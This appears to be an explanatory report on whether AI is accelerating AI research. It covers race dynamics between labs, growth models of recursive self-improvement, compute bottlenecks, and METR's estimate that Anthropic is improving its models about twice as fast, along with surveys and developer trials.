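Companies have the same problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two companies might both prefer that both slow down, but each has a reason to keep racing whatever it expects the other to do. Continuing lets it take the lead if the other slows down and keep up if the other doesn't.

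Amodei accepts that leads are short. Freedom Bunker reports that he thinks US developers are usually no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He called Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

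Advocates reply that this is a reason to slow down together. Anthropic has said it would slow or temporarily pause its work if its global competitors verifiably did the same. The letter asks for tools that would make such a deal possible, and Amodei's embedded evaluators could meanwhile let each company know whether its rivals were keeping their promises. This is a good answer for American companies, which a single government could also compel, but it doesn't help much with a foreign company that refuses to admit the evaluators.

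Amodei wants to negotiate with China while also putting pressure on it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to prevent the theft and unauthorised copying of American models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi summarises Amodei's view as that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is safer than Amodei does.

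A lead is more likely to survive one delay than a delay with every new model. If a 90-day wait added a full three months to each generation, two generations would erase a six-month lead unless China slowed as well or chip controls held it back. The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. Amodei does want to preserve the American lead, so Chinese officials have some reason to see the proposal that way.

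Still, the argument from competition assumes the winner can control what it builds. If fast automated research produced a system that nobody could control, building it first would be no advantage. Amodei also welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't limit research, but it is close to the incident sharing that Chan and colleagues recommend, and both governments can use one without falling behind the other.

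### Advocates who run AI companies

Several of the best-known advocates work for companies that are automating AI research as fast as they can. Amodei runs Anthropic, which went public in November. Alberto reports that some readers took his September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark and Pachocki signed the letter and co-wrote the paper.

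AI company executives have a financial interest in convincing people that AI is powerful, and perhaps in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But a real slowdown would cost their companies money, and they can see research that outsiders can't. Hinton, Bengio and Aguirre don't work for these companies and share many of the same fears, so the case doesn't depend on trusting the executives.

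A company's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its chief executive's essays. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's November plan but points out that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, that bill was an October industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since said that states should be free to adopt stronger protections and that passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts it, and suggests that somebody write the strong federal bill Amodei describes to see whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

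## Whether the feedback would sustain itself

Governments would have most reason to slow AI research if each improvement in AI brought the next one sooner. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues reduce this to whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. They calculate r from an equation that economists use for research of all kinds. Nobody has measured the equation's terms well for AI, and the published estimates are so uncertain that r could be above or below 1.

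### The growth model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it says:

g = θR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

- A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability.
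- g is the growth rate of A.
- R is research effort, which combines the work of people, AI systems and the computers that run experiments.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%.
- β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises.
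- θ (theta) is a constant that covers everything else affecting the pace.

Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which presents another growth model, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles everything in a factory can always double its output, but two research teams might produce the same blueprint, and the second copy is mostly worthless.

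As long as people do the research, a positive β means a company has to keep adding effort to maintain its pace. Cunningham and colleagues note this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company's hardware stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>, or A<sup>λ−β</sup>. As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller, although A keeps rising in both cases. The ratio λ/β is the r that Chan and colleagues use.

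### Two worked cases

Suppose A takes 12 months to double the first time, and β is 0.5. Each later doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. That factor is about 0.93 if λ is 0.6 and about 1.07 if λ is 0.4. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of AI research.

| Doubling of A | Months it takes if λ = 0.6 (λ/β = 1.2) | Months it takes if λ = 0.4 (λ/β = 0.8) |
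|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| 3rd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 4th | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| 5th | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 11th | 6.0 | 24.0 |

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling takes less than two months longer in the second case than in the first, and a single delayed training run could hide the difference. After ten doublings, progress is four times as fast in the first case as in the second. Even in the first case, the ten doublings take about seven and a half years, and the pace only doubles in that time. If the equation held forever, the remaining doublings would get so short that A would become infinite about 15 years after the start. No real software could do that, so λ/β would have to fall at some point.

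The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it speeds up. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't by itself mean an explosion within months. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling took 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 instead of 0.1.

### Estimates of the ratio

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to software research in a 2025 report for Forethought and argued that a self-sustaining acceleration is plausible once AI has automated AI research. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also considers how much automation initially speeds up research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which λ/β leaves out.

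The two reports agree partly because both rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The central values of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues report come from another study, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Whitfill also co-wrote two of the more sceptical papers discussed below, so the field is small and its researchers don't fall clearly into opposing groups.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio λ/β more simply. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. They use a 2024 estimate that the efficiency of AI software triples every year. Staff numbers and experimental computing at frontier developers have also each grown about threefold a year. That puts λ/β at about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

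### How strong the loop is now

In the worked cases, AI does all the research, so doubling A doubles R. Today people still do much of it, and better software raises R by less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply λ/β by the percentage rise in research effort that follows a 1% rise in software efficiency. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the product is above 1.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling A adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, research effort would also have to double over those 4.5 points, or grow by roughly 15% per point, for the next doubling of A to take no longer than the last.

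One estimate of how close companies are to the threshold for self-sustaining feedback comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain.

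Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. Several of the inputs could change that answer:

- The engineers probably overestimated their gain. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.
- Higher productivity on human tasks also overstates the effect on research, because people's work is only one part of R.
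- The average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.
- The growth rate of A is uncertain. A 2026 estimate by Ho that covers the whole of model development puts it at tenfold a year. If R still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it.
- R may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in R would push the threshold back up.

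The last two points support opposite conclusions, and no company has published enough about its spending to show which matters more. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe their calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

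The calibration also predates METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That finding doesn't show that λ/β is above 1, because the company was also adding chips and staff, which the calibrated model holds fixed.

### Can more researchers replace more computing?

An AI researcher that thinks of a better training method usually needs chips to test it. If the company can't get more chips, its millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

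They might also need fewer tests, because better researchers choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers' work can substitute for computing power. They collected data on wages, headcounts and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

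Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the companies responded by buying more computing per employee. If it is above 1, labour and computing can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, each becomes less useful without more of the other.

The main version gave an elasticity of 2.58, so a shortage of computing would not stop an explosion. Because larger models may need larger experiments, a second version counted how many experiments close to the size of the best current model a company could afford. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

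If the second version is right, self-sustaining acceleration would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because research would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers.

The data aren't enough to show which version is right. The companies don't publish their spending on experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing as training, at every company and in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the proportion has changed. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%, which would make the ratio nine to one rather than one to three.

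Even if computing limits research, the limit could be a long way off. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with fixed computing and an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would then make progress at most about 30 times as fast, which would still fit a year of progress into 12 days. With an elasticity of 0.5, and equal weight on labour and computing, the same formula allows research effort only to double. The two inputs are "complements" in both cases, so a government can't tell from that term alone how much research could speed up.

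Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and AI might improve their methods of prediction.

Training could run into a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some advances may therefore help little without ever larger training runs. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their companies kept buying more chips. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods.

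A successful company's supply of chips and data wouldn't stay fixed for long, because better models bring in revenue or investment that pays for more. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. It would run more slowly, because somebody has to build the chips and data centres, and political opposition could slow it further. Local objections contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

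### Training runs take time

A large training run can take three months or more, and adding AI researchers does not shorten it. This matters little if software efficiency doubles once a year, but in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, less time than such a run.

The company would then have to find improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch. It could keep improving an existing model with further training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given ability in less time. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't know how far either can go.

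### Why automating 90% of the work need not make research ten times as fast

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can take over tasks that used to fill 90 of them. If the AI works ten times as fast, it finishes those tasks in 9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast as before. If the AI works only twice as fast, the project takes 55 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. The project gets ten times faster only if the AI does its share instantly.

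The people who used to do the other tasks could help with the remaining ones. With ten times as many people and λ at 0.4, the last 10 days' work would go about 2.5 times as fast and take 4 days. The whole project would then take 13 days, making it 7.7 times as fast. Some tasks, such as deciding which experiment to fund, won't speed up even 2.5 times when ten times as many people work on them.

The speed of research depends heavily on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. If that share falls from 10% to 5%, AI's maximum speedup of the original team's work doubles, from 10 times to 20. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this in its model, where better technology both gets more AI research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A developer could get more research out of each chip for years and still wait on the same few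 people. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it can't show that automating the last human tasks would be enough for the feedback to sustain itself.

Software can have the same problem when AI improves only some of its parts. Cunningham and colleagues describe training that needs two processes, where total compute is the sum of what each process uses. Overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A<sub>1</sub> + 1/A<sub>2</sub>, where A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 2, A is 1. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises A to only about 1.8, and further improvements to that process alone cannot raise A above 2.

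Progress might go through a "growth spurt", meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while AI improves one process, then no longer meeting it once another process accounts for most of the cost. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

AI might also get much better at AI research without improving as much at other work, since training works best where a program can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a near-term acceleration is more likely in easily checked fields, including software and mathematics, than across all of AI's abilities. This might delay some effects on the wider economy, but it offers less reassurance about hacking, because hacking is also a software skill.

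### Do AI researchers run out of ideas?

In the growth model, having ten times as many AI researchers has the same effect as having ten times as many human researchers, apart from the duplication in λ. But copies of one AI model may all produce the same ideas. A July 2026 METR study led by Cunningham suggests that current agents run out of ideas quickly. The researchers had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible.

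The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agent to someone picking apples, who quickly takes the ones within reach and isn't helped by more time under the same tree. The agent's results come from a single run on one small model, so they are weak evidence about research at a frontier developer. A better model might also find improvements that more copies of the old one could not.

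### A burst that fades

If these limits keep λ/β below 1, progress on fixed hardware would eventually slow down, but automation could still cause a large jump first.

In the second worked case, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5. Software efficiency doubles every 12 months until AI takes over the research and multiplies research effort by 100. The growth rate then rises by a factor of 100<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 6.3, so the next doubling takes 1.9 months. Each doubling after that takes 7% longer than the last. Software efficiency still doubles more than five times in the first year, and it takes almost 12 years for the pace to fall back to one doubling a year.

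The jump could be much smaller if computing is scarce or a few tasks still require people. If research effort only tripled, the next doubling would take just under eight months. The size of the jump depends on how much effective research the new AI adds, which can't be estimated from λ/β alone. If a government asked companies only whether their research had become self-sustaining, they could truthfully answer no while AI was progressing faster than ever before.

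The jump would also come at the start, when officials would have had the least time to prepare. If research effort rose 100-fold, software efficiency would double about one and a half times in the three months covered by a developer's first quarterly summary to California. If the jump came when model A finished training in January, efficiency would double almost four times by the release of model B in September. At the old pace, that would have taken nearly four years.

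## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Using the growth model to forecast the next few years requires knowing how much AI speeds up research now. METR made the most thorough attempt to find out, working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and publishing its assessment on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and, on weaker evidence, that AI was probably responsible for most of the change.

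### What METR found at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, the use of AI, and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication.

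METR's main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

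The confidence interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether METR's main method is right. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR analysed the data in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, to 2.9.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the 1.4 partly reflects how other companies prepare their models for tests.

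### How test scores become a rate of progress

The index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a higher score than one that does equally well on easy ones, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. An average of test scores would be a poor measure of progress, because developers stop using a test once their models get nearly everything right.

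The zero point on such a scale is arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. But the number of points a company gains each year can be compared. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, the technology writer Eric Thomas gives an invented example of a company that doubles its rate from 15 points a year to 30. The real figures seem similar. In a short online post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts Anthropic's recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

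Benchmarks mostly cover work that a program or another model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful the work is. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of the group's shorter research updates, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing code changes that recent AI agents wrote for one popular coding benchmark.

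The evidence for an earlier acceleration, in 2024, also varies by test. Epoch AI found the acceleration in three of the four measures it checked, but not in WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of task, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

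The index could also understate the change. METR points to evidence that the models' real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than their scores, and that some growth rates have risen again recently.

### Why unreleased models change the picture

In April 2026, Anthropic published a report on the first of its Mythos models, which are larger than its Opus models. When a company moves to a larger kind of model, its score can jump once without any lasting change in the pace of progress. For example, if a company usually gains 15 points a year and a larger model adds 8 more, its score rises by 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual gain. The next year, it gains 15 points again.

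METR needed scores from models that came after Mythos to tell a single jump from a lasting acceleration. Anthropic had several that it hadn't released. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump, but that the unreleased ones rule it out.

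Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card, or technical report, that accompanied Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included more recent, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A jump and an acceleration could both have happened. dprkay replotted METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, so dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying networks. If so, the chart has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

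### Ruling out training compute

A company could also make faster progress by training its models with more computing power. Anthropic's training compute has grown enormously, but this would explain an acceleration in progress only if the compute had also started growing faster.

Suppose a company triples its training compute every year, and each tripling adds the same number of points to the index. If compute growth caused all the earlier progress, the company would have to increase its compute ninefold each year to double its rate of improvement. If compute growth caused only half, and better methods caused the rest and kept adding points at the same pace, the company would need a 27-fold increase each year.

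METR had internal figures for the compute used in each kind of training, and a change of that size should be easy to see in them. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

This doesn't rule out every effect of buying more chips, because companies also use chips to run experiments and the AI agents that help with research. More computing for agents is part of how AI speeds up research, but more computing for experiments is an alternative explanation, because it would help researchers even without AI assistance.

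### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. If the overall rate rose to 1.4 instead, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

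Even with training compute ruled out, something other than AI could have caused the acceleration. Thomas points out that a company can change its methods, data and organisation at the same time as it adopts AI tools. METR also relied on interviews and surveys, which suggested that using AI doubles the pace of progress but were hard to interpret. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

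*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, offers an explanation other than coding agents for why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic may therefore have just made the same training advance later.

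Epoch AI also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. This could help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025, so adding its models would raise the earlier rate and make the later change look smaller.

The next few models should help settle whether AI or a late advance in training made progress speed up. A training advance would make progress speed up once and then continue at a steady rate, as nostalgebraist thinks happened at OpenAI. If AI is the cause, progress should keep speeding up as the models get better at research. METR mentions recent increases in some growth rates, which would favour AI as the explanation, but outsiders can't check them well enough to decide.

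METR's findings support Ball's description because AI still contributes mostly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Research can accelerate this much without AI running it.

METR found no major shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

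Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the findings put Anthropic past a threshold in its safety policy (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She adds that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's measurement can't show whether it will compound, because the same change in speed could come from a feedback loop that sustains itself or from one that fades.

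### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration rose during 2026, though they are not directly comparable. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview said the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI and came mostly from engineering rather than research judgement. In August, the private version of the company's risk report gave a central estimate of just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that report. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and Anthropic still didn't claim a sustained doubling.

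These estimates can be lower than METR's estimate without contradicting it. Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling, while METR's figure of 1.9 includes progress from every cause. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI's effect is less than double by METR's figures.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But this share doesn't measure how much faster engineers work, because an engineer could spend all the time Claude saves on checking its code.

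A later measure is the share of AI research work that Claude "leads" with a person still approving it (level 4 on Epoch AI's scale), which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, though this is based on a short period at a single company.

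The 26% doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the company would still need 74% of the original time, so research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or much lower if people spend a long time correcting what Claude produces.

OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. On 6 September, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-specified research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, and people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours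 still needed a person to step in. A system that meets OpenAI's definition could save researchers a lot of time or only a little, depending on how much supervision it needs.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as contributors did between 2021 and 2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's output.

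Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as reading and planning experiments. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the model is:

research output = (code)<sup>0.5</sup> × (other work)<sup>0.5</sup>

With eight times as much code and no change in other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The increase is smaller than eightfold because researchers still have to decide what to code and interpret the results.

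This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, but nobody knows how well it can. Kwa found that it hardly matters:

- If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made them more than twenty times as fast at it. That leaves them plenty of time for other work.
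- If extra code is a good substitute, they spend more of their time coding. A smaller gain in coding speed, of roughly five times, then explains the eightfold rise.

Across a plausible range of assumptions, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91. Kwa also considers a model in which AI helps less with the most important code, which lowers the range to 2.3–2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5. He writes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

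The estimate depends on each line of code being worth as much as before, which is doubtful because AI often writes more lines than a person would to do the same thing. Among ten developers in an earlier METR trial, tasks done with AI added 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code as tasks done without it. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to around two.

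People also use AI to write code that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Kwa mentions a METR colleague's tool for drawing the links between tasks in a project. In an August 2025 Anthropic study, 27% of the work that staff did with Claude was work nobody would have done without it, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. Only 73 of every 100 tasks done with Claude would therefore have been done anyway, so a simple count would show a 37% increase even if AI hadn't sped up any of those 73. Some of the extra tasks may be valuable, but people had presumably left many undone because they weren't worth the effort.

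Even if researcher uplift is measured accurately, a company's research speeds up by less than that, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which the overall speedup is the uplift raised to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5.

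Working backwards with the formula, if AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, each researcher would need an uplift of about 2.6. That is close to Kwa's estimate, but this may be a coincidence, because Kwa's figure is for the spring and assumes that AI helps only with coding, while METR's covers models that Anthropic finished as late as October.

### What happened when METR timed developers

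A controlled trial can measure how AI affects developers' speed without judging how much their code is worth. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had believed AI made them about 20% faster.

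That result is now old, and METR (2026) doesn't treat it as a guide to newer tools. In August 2025, it began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Original developers, second trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
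| New developers, second trial | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The results from the second trial suggest that AI had started to help, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many of the people who benefited most didn't take part. More developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

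Agents also made the work harder to time. While an agent worked on one task, its user might start another, so METR couldn't tell how many hours each task had taken. The developers in these trials were working on open-source software, so even precise measurements might not apply to AI research at Anthropic.

### What staff believe about their own speed

Developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers in August 2025, and *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work to Claude. By March 2026, staff were reporting the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration.

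The highest figure comes from informal polls in October on Slack, the company's messaging system. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what people had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people gave quick answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Greenblatt's formula supports the second reason, since it implies that if everyone really had become 12 times as productive, research would be about 3.9 times as fast. That is still well above METR's highest estimate.

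In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had criticised a survey by the company for similar reasons. It objected to the number of people surveyed and how Anthropic had framed the questions, and cited its own earlier finding that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The rise from four to 12 may still reflect a real improvement, since staff can probably tell that a new model helps them more than the last one did, though they can't tell by how much.

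### Signs that the effect is smaller

If AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, it should perform much less impressively when tested alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, describes the experiment that Salvaggio cites, in which agents managed the engineering but handled the research poorly. The researchers who wrote two unpublished papers rejected both results from agents that used Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

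Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models are older than the ones METR examined at Anthropic. The results are also compatible with a large speedup, because an agent that can write all the code for a paper would save researchers a lot of time even if it couldn't choose a good approach by itself. But the results make it less likely that AI could soon replace those researchers.

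Ramez Naam finds a similar gap at OpenAI. On his reading, the company's results on tasks from its real research work stayed flat in 2026, while scores on general measures of ability kept rising. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern. It also suggests that a company's models can score higher on an index without getting much better at the company's own research. But Naam's evidence covers only how models perform on particular tasks, and staff may have become faster by learning to use those models better.

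Faster research should eventually produce more discoveries, which researchers can count without relying on benchmarks or surveys. METR describes how Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush took this approach in August, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But the discoveries that matter most here are better ways to train models, which companies usually keep secret, so developers could be finding them much faster without any change in the public record.

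### The main measures compared

| Measure | Value | Who measured it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8); 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods | METR | What caused the change, or whether it extends to messy tasks |
| The same comparison with all developers' models | 1.4 times as fast | METR | Whether Anthropic understated its earlier results or other companies tune more to benchmarks |
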